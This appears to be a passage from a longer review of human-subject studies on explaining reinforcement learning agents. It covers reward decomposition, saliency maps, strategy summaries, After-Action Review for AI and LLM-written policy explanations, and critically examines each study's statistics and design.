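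Players generally put 16 workers on the minerals at a base, but AlphaStar often used more than 20. The commentators first treated this as a mistake. As AlphaStar kept winning, one of them, Artosis, went back through the replays and found that the extra workers did bring in more income. He suggested that they might also be insurance against raids or be meant for the next base. Penney and colleagues compare his explanation to the rationales in the Frogger work, since it gives a reason someone might use extra workers, which may not be AlphaStar's reason. Artosis himself warned, "You don't want to just rationalize everything".

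MaNa's attempts to interpret AlphaStar's moves may have led him to lose a game. He was losing 4–0 and assumed that a series of bizarre moves by AlphaStar was part of a "master plan". He later thought he had misjudged the game and should have won it. He also complained that he could find no consistent tendencies in his opponent's play. One likely reason is that "AlphaStar" was several agents, each trained differently.

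### What observers think a learning agent is doing

In these studies, people chose what to ask. In *Can you see how I learn?* (2025), Hilpert, Baraka and colleagues instead asked observers what was going on inside agents that were still learning.

In their first experiment, nine people watched videos of an agent learning to cross a frozen lake without falling through holes in the ice. It used tabular Q-learning, like the Frogger agent. The participants thought aloud, and the researchers asked them what was going on in the agent's "brain" and why it was doing what it did. This produced 264 statements, of which 127 fell under four themes:

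- *Goals* (23 statements), such as "It is trying to avoid the ice".
- *Knowledge* (36), such as having memorised which squares to avoid.
- *Decision-making* (50), such as trying out moves or following a system.
- *Learning mechanisms* (18), such as "mapping certain actions to certain states", which is a fair description of tabular Q-learning.

The other half included descriptions of the scene and remarks about the agent's feelings or what it could see.

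The second experiment, with 34 people online, avoided the word "brain" and replaced the game's elf with robots. A cleaning robot used Q-learning to learn to collect dirt without breaking vases, and a robot arm used neural networks to learn to push a box of medicine across a table. Participants watched three clips of each robot, from early, middle and late in training, and answered a question on every theme after each clip. Their 816 answers contained 1,105 separate statements.

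People described the robots as acting on expected outcomes, for example by planning a route, in 90 statements. They mentioned past experience in another 65 and random or trial-and-error behaviour in 49, and in 28 they denied that the robot was making decisions at all. When describing how the robots learned, they mentioned feedback 81 times, exploration 59 times and reasoning 27 times.

The questionnaire asked about each of the four themes by name, so this experiment was almost certain to find them, although Hilpert and colleagues present it as confirmation. The most common type of statement, with 276 mentions, concerned goals such as finding the dirt or moving the box to its target. The researchers had told participants the robots' objectives and rewards beforehand, so many of these answers may repeat the briefing. The finer divisions within each theme are more informative, though the researchers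 did not measure whether separate coders would agree on them.

Participants' estimates of how much each robot had learned rose closely in line with its actual rewards. The study did not score their accounts of how the robots worked, but some were clearly wrong. One person thought the cleaning robot was "Calculating the right path where the dirt is", although it was only looking up stored numbers, as the Frogger agent did.

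Such mistakes can matter when the person observing an agent is also training it. Hilpert and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people training an agent used rewards to communicate with it, as they might with a person, while the agent was only maximizing its reward. The trainers kept doing this even when it hindered the agent's learning.

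## Explanation displays and structured review in a strategy game

The students who watched StarCraft in pairs often missed events, so they could not ask about them. The same research group at Oregon State University later built simpler games for its experiments, in which an agent makes one decision at a time. In one experiment, people saw different displays of the agent's calculations. In another, everyone saw the same display, but only half of the participants had to answer a series of questions about it. The displays improved people's written accounts of the agent but did not reliably improve their predictions. The questions were part of a package that nearly tripled the share of the agent's faults that participants found, though participants still missed most of the faults.

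### Fourteen decisions in a tank game

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, recruited 124 students from outside computer science who had never taken an AI course. Most had played strategy games for at least ten hours. The agent controlled a tank in the middle of a map with four quadrants, and on each turn it had to attack an object in one of them, such as an enemy fort. It gained points for damage to enemies and lost points for damage to its own side. After destroying its target, the tank moved to a new map with its remaining health. Attacking a large fort could therefore earn more points but shorten the tank's life.

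All participants worked through the same 14 decisions in a two-hour session. Before each one, they clicked on the object they expected the agent to attack and wrote down why. They then saw what it did, along with any explanation their group received. One group saw saliency maps, one saw reward bars, one saw both and one saw neither. At the end, they all wrote down how they thought the agent made its decisions.

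### Reward bars

Like the Frogger agent, the tank agent took the action with the highest Q-value, although its values came from neural networks instead of a table. A Q-value is a single number, so it doesn't show what the agent expects to gain and what it expects to lose. Reward decomposition splits the number by type of reward. The designers choose a set of types, and the agent learns a separate value Q_c for each type *c*. The total is their sum:

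Q(*s*, *a*) = Σ Q_c(*s*, *a*)

The tank agent had six types, covering damage to and destruction of enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns or cities. In the invented example below, the table omits the two types that are zero.

| Expected reward from | Attack the large fort | Attack the small fort |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to enemy forts | 90 | 40 |
| Destruction of enemy forts | 60 | 100 |
| Damage to friendly forts | −10 | −25 |
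| Damage to towns and cities | −15 | −20 |
| **Total, Q(*s*, *a*)** | **125** | **95** |

The agent attacks the large fort because its total of 125 is higher than the small fort's 95. Participants saw the parts of each possible target's total as a bar chart. Here the bars would show that the agent expects 40 more points from destruction if it attacks the small fort, but 50 more from damage if it attacks the large one. A reader might conclude from the bars, but not from the totals alone, that the agent will switch to the small fort once the large one has little health left.

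These bars are more faithful than the Frogger rationales because the agent chooses by adding up these numbers. But they don't explain why a particular number is 90 and not 50, or show whether the predicted points would come on the next turn or several turns later. Designers could show the timing by also splitting each Q-value by time step, since a Q-value estimates a sum of future rewards.

### Saliency maps

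A saliency map colours the parts of an agent's input according to how strongly they affect its output. To make one, Anderson and colleagues' program changed one property of one object on the board, gave the altered board *s′* to the network and measured how far the value moved:

saliency = |Q_c(*s′*, *a*) − Q_c(*s*, *a*)|

The program removed tanks, turned friends into enemies, turned large objects into small ones, turned cities into forts, and raised and lowered each object's health by 30 per cent. Each kind of change had its own map, on which brighter colours meant a larger effect. If lowering the large fort's health cut its damage bar from 90 to 65, and raising its health had a smaller effect, the fort would score 25 on the health map for that bar.

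The researchers told participants that the maps were "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall". This comparison is easy to grasp but somewhat misleading, because the network takes in the whole board at once and the map measures sensitivity. The formula also discards the direction of the effect. A bright fort on the health map shows that the fort's health matters, but not whether the agent prefers strong or weak targets, which someone predicting its next attack needs to know.

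### Marking the written accounts

To turn the written accounts into mental-model scores, the researchers used four ideas that the designers wanted the agent to follow. Each was worth 25 points:

- The agent acts consistently.
- It tries to maximise its score.
- It attacks enemies rather than friends.
- It prefers large targets (12.5 points) and healthy ones (12.5 points).

Answers earned 5 or 10 more points for finer observations and lost up to 15 for mistakes, as when someone wrote that the tank was trying to preserve itself. Two researchers, one of whom had helped design the agent, separately coded a fifth of the answers and agreed about 90 per cent of the time.

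People who saw both displays scored significantly higher than people who saw neither (p = 0.005), and the published statistics imply a gap of about 23 points. Anderson and colleagues conclude that both displays were needed for a significant improvement, but the result doesn't show that both were better than the reward bars alone. People who saw the bars, with or without the maps, also scored significantly higher as a group than people who didn't (p = 0.012). The same comparison for the maps fell short of significance (p = 0.086), so the evidence that the bars helped is stronger.

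The bars may have helped newcomers most. Among people who saw no display, those with experience of strategy games tended to write better accounts (r = 0.44), and the pattern was similar among those who saw only maps (r = 0.31). The pattern disappeared in the two groups that saw bars, possibly because the bars showed novices what experienced players could work out by watching.

The bars also exposed a fault in the agent, which expected heavy penalties for harming friends even when it was attacking enemies. During training, it had sometimes attacked its own side when acting at random, and its estimates still allowed for such accidents after the random actions had stopped. Of the 62 people who saw the bars, eight mentioned this "paranoia", as the researchers call it. Nobody who hadn't seen the bars did.

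The scores should be read with caution because some participants may have earned marks by repeating what the researchers had told them. The researchers had introduced the bars as "the AI's prediction for the score it will receive in the future", and a quarter of the basic marks were for saying that the agent maximised its score. Of the 46 people who said so, 36 had seen the bars.

The answer key is also questionable. Participants gained marks for saying that the agent preferred healthy targets and lost marks for saying that it picked off weak ones. Yet one participant with no display correctly predicted the sixth decision, reasoning that the target had "the lowest health of all of the enemy objects". The key recorded the designers' summary of their agent, and a participant could agree with that summary and still be wrong about a particular move.

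### The predictions

The prediction results were much less encouraging. Accuracy varied widely between decisions, no group did best throughout, and no group showed signs of improving with practice. At three of the 14 decisions, people who saw both displays were the least accurate and people who saw neither were the most accurate.

The reward bars seemed to help at the three decisions where an enemy tank was on the map. At one of these, the tank was threatening a friendly city, and many people expected the agent to attack it. The agent attacked a different enemy, and 77 per cent of participants predicted wrongly. None of the six reward types was for hitting tanks, so people who had studied the bars could see that the agent had little to gain from attacking one. At two other decisions, the agent chose a target that was neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, and no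 group did better than the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

Anderson and colleagues argue that averaging over such different situations would hide effects that cancel each other out. That is a fair point, but with four groups and 14 decisions, some group will come top on each decision even if the differences are due to chance. The enemy-tank pattern has a plausible explanation but still needs to be tested on new decisions.

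Participants' reasons suggest why the bars didn't help more. People who had seen the bars tried to predict what the next set would look like about 3.4 times each over the 14 decisions, compared with once for people who saw only maps. The group with only bars also mentioned the current state of the board less often than any other group. These participants had learned to think in the terms of the explanation, but the bars for each decision appeared only after the prediction. To use the bars properly, participants would have had to estimate six values for each of four targets in their heads.

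### The mental cost

People who saw the bars reported significantly more mental demand than people who saw only the maps (p = 0.007). Those who saw both displays also had trouble finishing in time, although they had 12 minutes for the first decision and 8 for each of the others. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019), an earlier and shorter account of the experiment, reports that this group ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. One member of the group wrote that it was "confusing all around to figure out the main factor".

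People who saw both displays had more to read than the two separate displays combined. Those who saw only maps had one row of them, for the action the agent took, while those who saw both displays had four rows. The extra maps, rather than the combination itself, may have caused much of the strain, and they may also explain part of any benefit of seeing both displays.

### Choosing which moments to show

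The tank agent made only 14 decisions, so everyone could see all of them. For an agent that makes thousands, someone has to choose which to show. A strategy summary is a short set of clips chosen to show how an agent generally behaves. *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) tested such summaries on 133 people online, with agents that played Pacman, an arcade game in which the player eats pellets in a maze while avoiding ghosts.

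Their program scored the importance of each moment by the gap between the agent's two best options:

*I*(*s*) = highest Q-value − second-highest Q-value

If the best two moves in an empty corridor are worth 50 and 49, the choice hardly matters and the importance is 1. If a ghost is close and the best two moves are worth 50 and 10, the importance is 40. The program picked five important moments that did not look too alike and showed each with the ten steps before and after it. Other participants saw random clips of the agent's play. Half of the participants in each condition also saw saliency maps laid over the video.

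The researchers trained three agents on different rewards. One earned the normal game score, one earned rewards only for power pills, which let Pacman eat the ghosts, and one received an extra penalty when a ghost caught it. Participants picked the objects that mattered most to each agent. They also compared the agents in pairs and chose which one they would want to play on their behalf, earning a bonus if they picked the one that scored more.

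Among people who saw no maps, watching the important moments raised the average score for identifying objects from 1.5 to 2.5. It also raised the number of correct choices between agents from 1.63 to 2.1 out of three, where guessing would give 1.5. Among people who saw maps, watching the important moments raised the object score from 0.73 to 2.55, but the improvement in choosing between agents wasn't statistically significant. Adding maps made no significant difference to either task, whichever clips people saw. However, Huber and colleagues found some evidence that maps helped people see what information an agent was using.

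This is stronger evidence than the written accounts from the tank game. The researchers set the agents' rewards and measured their game scores, so they could check participants' answers more reliably. Choosing an agent to act for you is also close to a real decision about reliance. The results favour showing people well-chosen moments over adding colour to whichever moments they happen to see.

Saliency maps may still be useful for finding faults that a measure of sensitivity can reveal. Anderson and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Greydanus and others added "hint" pixels to game images so that some agents learned to rely on them. Saliency maps helped people without AI training recognise those agents, because the maps highlighted the wrong part of the image.

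### An agent whose forecasts people can check

In Dodge, Anderson and colleagues' *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, the Oregon group says it suspected that people had struggled to form a coherent model of the tank agent because the agent had no coherent model of its own. The agent estimated the value of each action without predicting what would happen afterwards, so the researchers next built one that looks ahead.

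The agent plays Tug of War, a game made with StarCraft II's editing tools. Two AI players face each other across two lanes, with a base at each end of each lane. In every round, they can buy buildings that produce troops, which march down the lane and fight automatically. A player wins by destroying one of the opponent's bases. If every base is still standing after 40 rounds, the player with the weakest base loses.

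The agent uses two neural networks. One forecasts the next state of the game from both players' moves. The other ranks the available moves and estimates the chances of winning from a given state. At each decision, the agent keeps its 20 most promising moves and considers up to ten enemy replies to each. It forecasts the resulting states, looks ahead one more round in the same way and estimates the chances of winning from the states it reaches. It then picks the move that does best if the enemy also plays well. The forecasts form a branching diagram called a search tree. Displaying the full tree would be faithful, because the agent chooses its move from it, but nobody could read it all.

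Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, asked 22 people to assess this agent. Half of them could see its forecasts, while the rest saw only its possible moves and their estimated values. People with forecasts made 48 remarks that drew on the explanation, compared with 20 from the others. People without forecasts objected to the agent's strategy, asking for example why it had not spent all its money. People with forecasts could also catch it being wrong about the game. "Only 2 immortals were created," one of them wrote. "Prediction of marines was wrong." (Both are types of troops.)

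The groups were too small to compare statistically. People with access to the tree still invented reasons for the agent's decisions. In a separate think-aloud study with 11 people, one participant felt certain that the agent was trying to destroy a particular enemy base. The tree could not have shown a plan that long-term, because the agent looked only two rounds ahead.

### The seven steps of After-Action Review for AI

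The researchers also noticed that participants had to invent their own way of working through the tree to understand the agent. To give them a structured process, the researchers borrowed the After-Action Review, which the US Army devised in the 1970s for discussing training exercises. Hospitals and fire crews have since adapted it. Dodge and colleagues cite an analysis of 61 studies that found a moderate benefit, although in those studies people reviewed the performance of other people.

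Their version, After-Action Review for AI, guides one person through an assessment of an agent:

1. *Define the rules.* How will the review work, and what is the situation?
2. *Explain the agent's objective.* What is it trying to achieve?
3. *Review what was supposed to happen.* What should the agent do next?
4. *Identify what happened.* What did it do?
5. *Examine why it happened.* Why did it do that? (The reviewer also sees the agent's explanation here.)
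6. *Formalise the learning.* Would you let the agent make this decision for you, and what would you change?
7. *Formalise the learning overall.* What went well or badly, and what should be different next time?

The reviewer repeats steps 3 to 6 for each decision. In step 3, they commit to an opinion before they see the agent's choice, so that they don't simply go along with it. In step 5, they are asked for reasons, which is Level 3 talk in Ericsson and Simon's scheme. Many people in the think-aloud study said the questions kept their thinking organised. One experienced player said they hadn't needed the help, and another participant found the questions repetitive.

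### Ten faults in a search tree

Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI’s Faults with AAR/AI*, tested whether the review helps people find errors. Their 65 participants had played strategy games but had no training in AI. Everyone received a tutorial and watched a replay of the same game, which paused at two decisions. At each pause, they predicted the agent's move, saw what it did and then searched the same tree for problems. The tree showed five of the agent's 20 candidate moves: the best two, a middling one and the worst two. The groups differed in what they did with it:

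| | Review group (33 people) | Comparison group (32 people) |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing the agent's move | Wrote what it did, why, and what they would change | Wrote what it did |
| On finding a problem | Marked it, wrote what was wrong, why, and what they would change, and could give it a label | Marked and described it |
| Order of work | Had to finish one row of the tree before starting another | Could move around freely |

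The trees contained ten known faults, five at each decision. All ten were based on the agent's own errors, but people in pilot sessions rarely found the subtle ones, so the researchers exaggerated nine of the ten. Some changes were large, including one that turned a predicted win into a predicted loss. As a result, the displayed trees no longer quite matched the agent's calculations, and participants were looking for fairly conspicuous errors.

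One fault concerned immortals, the most expensive troops. In one branch of the tree, the enemy buys its first building that produces them. A building produces one immortal per round, so the next state can contain at most one, but the tree showed two. To catch the error, a participant had to read the enemy's purchase, remember the production rule and count the troops in the forecast.

The error came from the network that forecasts the next state. It had learned how the game works from examples, with no constraint to keep its forecasts within the production rule. As a result, the agent estimated its chances from an impossible position. A good answer to the review questions would be that the forecast has two immortals, that the agent has misjudged what one building can produce, and that there should be one immortal at most.

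The other five faults were in the estimates of who would win. In one, the agent had lost because its base had no health left, but the tree still predicted a win.

### What the review achieved

Participants could earn one point for marking a fault in the right place and another for describing it correctly, with half a point for a partial description. Recall is the share of the 20 available points that a person earned. Precision compares those points with the number of problems the person reported, so it falls when they report things that are not among the ten faults. These are the averages:

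| | Review group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Recall | 0.233 | 0.080 |
| Precision | 0.179 | 0.116 |

The difference in recall was large and highly significant (p < 0.0001), while the difference in precision was barely significant (p = 0.046). The rise in precision is still notable because people who report more problems usually raise more false alarms. More people in the review group found each of the ten faults, including one that nobody in the comparison group found.

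Khanna and colleagues also write that the review group was almost six times as likely to find any particular fault. That figure is an odds ratio, which is larger than the corresponding ratio of probabilities. If the chance of finding a fault rises from 10 to 40 per cent, the odds rise sixfold, from 1:9 to 2:3, but the chance only quadruples. Average recall in this experiment roughly tripled.

Even with the review, people missed more than three-quarters of the faults, most of which were easier to see than the agent's natural errors. The low precision looks worse than it is, because the researchers told participants "If you think it's a problem, it's a problem" but credited only the ten faults on their list, and counted repeated reports of the same fault only once. Khanna and colleagues think the two-hour sessions were too short. Longer sessions might well help, but one person finding little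 wrong in a review like this is not enough reason to approve an agent.

### Which part of the review helped?

The review group had extra questions, labels and a fixed order of work, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. A fixed order might help just by stopping people from skipping parts of the tree. People who named problems after concepts from AI, arithmetic or the game tended to score higher (correlations of 0.46 to 0.54). Labelling may have helped them, or they may have chosen better names because they understood the problem.

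The review group also spent significantly more time on both decisions, so some of its advantage may have come from looking for longer and reporting more. If the comparison group had made 13.2 reports each at its own precision of 0.116, its recall would have been about 0.15, roughly halfway from its actual recall to the review group's 0.233. This rough estimate is probably too high, because people tend to find the easiest faults first. Better reports could therefore explain a good part of the gap. A follow-up study could tell a comparison group to search for as long as the review group did.

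Predicting the agent's move beforehand can't explain the difference, because both groups did it. Dodge and colleagues consider this step important for keeping people engaged, but acknowledge that they never tested it separately. The review did not seem to add much effort, since the groups' workload ratings did not differ significantly. However, 14 of the 65 people didn't fill in the workload questionnaire.

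### Explaining an agent and being shown explanations

Khanna and colleagues' experiment is the best evidence so far that people can make better use of an explanation when they have to explain the agent themselves. Both groups had the same tree, but the group that had to say why the agent acted and what it should have done found more of the faults. This fits the think-aloud studies pooled by Fox, Ericsson and Best, in which people performed better when they explained their thoughts but not when they only voiced them.

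The two experiments don't show whether the review questions in Tug of War helped more than the displays in the tank game, because they used different agents and measured different skills. Everyone in the tank game also wrote a reason for every prediction, including the people who saw no display, so that experiment measured what displays add for people who are already explaining the agent. The Tug of War experiment measured what a review adds for people who already have a display, and no group did the review without the tree. To compare the two, researchers would need to vary both in one experiment, give every group the same time and use a test that people can take without a display, such as predicting the agent's next move.

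I suspect that much of the benefit came from asking what should change. To say how many immortals there should be, reviewers have to count them and recall the rule, which is enough to expose the error. They don't need to explain correctly why the network went wrong. Nisbett and Wilson's work gives reason to doubt that they would, and the researchers did not score participants' answers about causes separately. If so, the review helps because it makes people check the agent against something they know, and it might help much less when they don't understand the agent's task.

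The experiment also did not test whether the review leads to better decisions about when to rely on the agent. The earlier version included a question about whether reviewers would let the agent decide for them, but Khanna and colleagues' version did not. Some of the ten faults were in forecasts for moves the agent had ranked near the bottom and was not going to make. Besides finding faults, a supervisor has to judge which ones could change what the agent does.

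## Explanations tested by prediction, and why ratings can mislead

The displays in the tank game did not reliably help people predict the agent's behaviour, but explanations in words sometimes do. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) fitted a simple model to an agent's behaviour and had a language model describe it in words. People who read these explanations predicted the agent's next move much more accurately, but liked them no better than explanations that helped far less. Other studies have found similar gaps between ratings and performance. Some evidence also suggests that prediction tests may not show well how people use explanations when making decisions.

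### Fitting a decision tree to an agent

The agents are a medic and an engineer in a simulated disaster zone of 20 rooms. The engineer can clear rubble, which may hide victims, and the medic can rescue them. On each turn, an agent either does its job or moves to a neighbouring room. The researchers wrote three strategies for the pair:

- *Search*: explore every room before clearing rubble or rescuing anyone.
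- *Rescue*: clear rubble and rescue victims as they turn up.
- *Fixed*: follow a set pattern of movement and ignore everything else.

To explain a move, the system first trains a decision tree to copy the agent's policy π. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. It serves here as a surrogate, a simpler model that stands in for the agent. Training looks for the tree π̂ with the smallest average error over the states visited:

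average of *L*(π(*s*), π̂(*s*))

where *L* is the penalty for choosing a different action from the agent.

If the tree learned only from the agent's own games, one wrong move could take it into a situation it had never seen, where it would probably make more mistakes. The researchers therefore used a training method called DAgger, which lets the tree play and adds the agent's choices in the situations the tree reaches to the training data. The method doesn't require looking inside the agent, so it works for a neural network or any other policy that researchers can run and record.

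For each move, the system follows the tree's questions from the top down to the action and lists the answers, such as "room (2, 2) contains rubble". This list is the decision path. A language model writes the explanation from the path, the move, the rules of the game and three worked examples. In one example, an expert infers that the engineer "is primarily looking for rooms containing rubble" and may be heading east to reach one.

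The Frogger rationales depended only on the board and the move, *r* = *g*(*s*, *a*). Here the explanation also depends on the policy, by way of the tree:

*r* = *g*(path of π̂ in *s*, *a*)

If one engineer goes east to find rubble and another goes east to explore, their decision trees should test different conditions, and the language model can generate different explanations.

The explanation can still be wrong about the cause. The trees chose the same action as the agent 83 to 100 per cent of the time in the rescue game, but only 75 to 78 per cent in two other games. The system explains a move only when the tree and the agent agree on it, but the tree can choose the same action for a different reason. A tree trained on the delivery robot might learn that the robot turns back at five o'clock and miss the role of the battery. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation is not guaranteed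 to match the agent's real decision process, but argue that it only has to be faithful enough to be useful.

### What the language model assumes without the tree

Before testing people, the researchers checked by hand whether explanations written by GPT-4 identified the agent's strategy. They compared explanations based on the decision path, on raw examples of the agent's past situations and moves, and on neither.

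In some situations, the same move suited both Search and Rescue. When the agent was following Rescue, GPT-4 usually named the right strategy whatever information it had, because by default it tended to treat rescuing as the agents' priority. This default was wrong when the agent was following Search or Fixed, and only giving GPT-4 the decision path corrected it. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

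| | Decision path | Raw examples | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified Search from an ambiguous move | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Identified the Fixed strategy | 80 | 5 | 0 |
| Predicted the next move under Fixed | 40 | 65 | 35 |

Without the path, GPT-4 did much the same as the Frogger generator, giving reasons that a sensible player might have had.

The results for the Fixed strategy show that a test of next-move prediction can rank worse explanations above better ones. With raw examples, GPT-4 was nearly always wrong about the strategy, yet it predicted the next move better than it did with the decision path. The examples showed the agent moving north and south, which was enough to guess the next step without knowing the reason for it. The path covered only the current move and often left out what GPT-4 needed to predict the next one.

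### Twenty-nine people predict the next move

The participants were mainly university students. They watched an animation of an agent's recent moves, without knowing its strategy, and predicted what it would do next. They then read an explanation, marked anything in it they thought was false, and predicted again. The language model wrote some explanations, using either the decision path or raw examples. Others came from a template that spelled out the path, or from a human expert. In separate questions, participants compared pairs of explanations and said which was more helpful.

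| Path-based explanations compared with | Odds of a correct prediction | Which people found more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 14 times as high | (not compared) |
| Explanations from raw examples | 18 times as high | No significant difference |
| The template | 4 times as high | Path-based |
| The human expert | No significant difference | The expert's |

If half of the predictions were right without an explanation, odds 14 times as high would mean 93 per cent were right with one. The estimate of 14 is imprecise, since its standard error implies a range of roughly 6 to 33.

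The paper is also inconsistent about which ratio belongs to which baseline. The table above follows its appendix, which names the baseline beside each number. The main text lists the same numbers in an order that implies 4 for no explanation, 14 for raw examples and 18 for the template. The appendix, which gives 14 for no explanation, is probably right. Participants made a prediction without an explanation every time, so that comparison has the most data and should have the smallest standard error, and the ratio of 14 does have the smallest. Either way, the path-based explanations beat all three baselines.

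Some of the gain over no explanation could come from a second look at the same situation. That can't account for the gain over raw examples, because people shown raw examples also got a second look after a first prediction. But the instructions may have exaggerated the differences. Participants were told to predict the next move "based on the explanation provided", so those who received a misleading explanation were in effect told to follow it.

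The comparison between the language model and the human expert depends on only 16 pairs of predictions, those in which one's explanation led to a right answer and the other's to a wrong one. The published p-value of 0.455 implies that these pairs split 10 to 6, which is too little evidence to conclude that the language model explained the agents as well as the expert did.

### Liking an explanation and spotting its errors

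If Zhang and colleagues had only asked which explanations people found helpful, they would have concluded that the decision path added nothing to raw examples. They would also have judged the expert's explanations clearly better than the path-based ones, although the prediction test found no such difference.

In interviews afterwards, some participants said they noticed that an explanation based on raw examples did not fit the agent's strategy. They still liked it as much as the other explanation or more, because it could have been true of another agent. They seem to have judged whether the explanation was reasonable, as people did with the Frogger rationales.

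The statements participants marked as false also had no significant relationship to those that were false (odds ratio 1.6, p = 0.61). Zhang and colleagues conclude that people cannot reliably detect such errors. The data are too limited to be conclusive, because the standard error allows for an odds ratio anywhere from about 0.3 to 10, but they give no evidence that developers can rely on readers to catch the mistakes.

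The false statements did not significantly reduce the accuracy of people's predictions either, possibly because a mistake about a distant room may be irrelevant to the next move. Such a mistake could still matter a good deal to someone who relied on the explanation for another purpose, such as deciding which rooms were safe.

### Explaining with rewards and pictures

*Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* reports a similar test with 81 people. Its system trains an extra model for each source of reward *c*, such as a goal or a dangerous object, to estimate how strongly that source affects each action:

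*U_c*(*s*, *a*) = |*r_c*| + γ max *U_c*(*s′*, *a′*)

Here *r_c* is the reward from that source, *s′* is the next state, and γ is a discount that makes distant rewards count for less. The absolute value makes penalties positive, so a high value means a strong influence, whether good or bad. The system can compare these values along two routes to generate explanations, such as that one route passes "dangerous blue obstacles" and the other "feels safer".

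Participants first guessed whether an agent would go up or down. The researchers chose which objects were dangerous after the guess, so that everyone was wrong. Participants then saw the right answer, with or without an explanation, and made two more predictions. Both predictions were right for 18 of the 21 people who read the new explanations (86 per cent) and 11 of the 20 who saw only the answer (55 per cent). The figure was 63 per cent for people who saw a map of the agent's values and 67 per cent for those who saw the average Q-value of each route. The new explanations did significantly better than no explanation, but not significantly better than the map or the Q-values.

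In this experiment, ratings tracked performance. Of the people who described their explanation as useful, 89 per cent got both predictions right. Researchers could only learn this by measuring both ratings and performance.

Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, used pictures to explain an agent's decisions. Their agent has a world model, a network that predicts what the world will look like after an action. They added a second network that works backwards, generating a picture of the situation in which the agent would have taken the action the user expected. If a robot ignores a cup, for example, the picture might show the cup in another place.

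The researchers trained agents to make coffee in a simulated world with a fixed layout, then made them fail by removing, moving or blocking an object. Seventy people watched four of these failures and tried to identify each cause by choosing an object and a description of what had happened to it. There were 16 combinations, so guessing would be right about 6 per cent of the time. People who saw the generated pictures were right 65 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for people who saw only snapshots of what had happened. People had the most trouble when the researchers had removed an object that the recipe did not need. In that case, 27 per cent identified the cause with the pictures and 3 per cent without them.

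This is a large improvement on a useful task, although the pictures nearly showed the answer. People who saw them also reported less mental effort, more satisfaction and more trust. The higher trust is harder to interpret, because the agent had just failed all four times.

### Predicting an AI and deciding with its help

Most people who use an AI want to make a good decision, and predicting the AI is only a means to that. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, call prediction a proxy task, a stand-in for the decisions people would make with the AI's help. They tested whether studying predictions and studying those decisions lead to the same conclusions. Their AI only judged photographs of meals and was not an agent, and the researchers simulated it to control its mistakes.

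The AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on a plate, and it was right about 18 of 24 plates. It explained half of its answers with four photographs of meals it considered similar, and the other half with a list of the main ingredients it had recognised. Some explanations revealed its mistakes, such as taking churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce.

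In an online experiment, 183 people who knew the true fat content predicted the AI's answer. In another, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendation with explanations, 19 saw the recommendation alone and 18 had no help.

| | Example photographs | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI** | | |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| People who trusted this version more | 58% | 42% |
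| **Deciding with its help** | | |
| Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| People who trusted this version more | 35% | 65% |

When people made their own decisions, they accepted 52 per cent of the AI's wrong answers with ingredient lists and 37 per cent with photographs, a difference the prediction task had not revealed. Yet most of them trusted and preferred the version with ingredient lists. The people who had only predicted the AI's answers trusted and preferred the version with photographs.

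Explanations helped overall. People were right 46 per cent of the time with no AI, 68 per cent with recommendations alone and 74 per cent with both recommendations and explanations.

Buçinca and colleagues think the difference comes from attention. People have to study an explanation to predict the AI's decision from it, but people making their own decision can ignore the explanation and accept the AI's recommendation. Participants in the prediction experiment found the ingredient lists more demanding. The researchers suspect that people in the decision experiment avoided this effort by relying on the AI, and perhaps took the more demanding explanations as a sign that the AI was competent.

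Buçinca and colleagues also asked 11 people, mostly graduate students, to make the decisions while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the photographs, as in the prediction experiment but not the decision experiment. The researchers suspect that talking made these participants study the explanations. If so, think-aloud studies may overestimate how much attention people ordinarily pay to explanations. The studies pooled by Fox, Ericsson and Best give some reason to doubt that talking had this effect, because thinking aloud alone did not change performance in them. The reversal could also be due to who took part, since there were only 11 participants and they came from a different population.

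The researchers repeated both online experiments and got the same main results, but the case against prediction tests is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Each participant saw only three mistakes with each kind of explanation. More importantly, participants predicted the AI's answer about the same plate that the explanation described, which tests whether they can read an explanation, not whether they learned anything they can apply to a new case. The tests in the rescue game and in *Experiential Explanations* were more demanding because participants had to predict a later move.

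The case against ratings is stronger because the same people gave the ratings and made the decisions. Buçinca and colleagues also cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times as much when misleading explanations hid its bias.

### How closely people read explanations

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, found more direct evidence that people skim. Their 283 participants predicted whether each of 15 university students would drop out, once before and once after seeing the AI's suggestion. Some saw only the suggestion, while others also saw which facts about the student had most influenced it, shown as highlighting, a bar chart or text.

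As an attention check, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer in one explanation. Of the people shown that explanation, 87 per cent missed the instruction. In 45 per cent of all cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the stage that showed the explanation. The researchers first took this to mean that hardly anyone had engaged with the task, but later decided the check was too well hidden. It appeared in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice and people had little reason to read on. Participants spent about half as long on the AI's suggestion when it agreed with them as when it did not.

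Skimming did not seem to make people less accurate. Final choices made in under two seconds were right 75 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for those that took over 20 seconds, perhaps because people spent longer on hard cases. Overall accuracy rose from 65.5 per cent before people saw the AI's suggestion to 72.3 per cent afterwards. But the AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases, so someone who accepted every suggestion would have scored 73 per cent.

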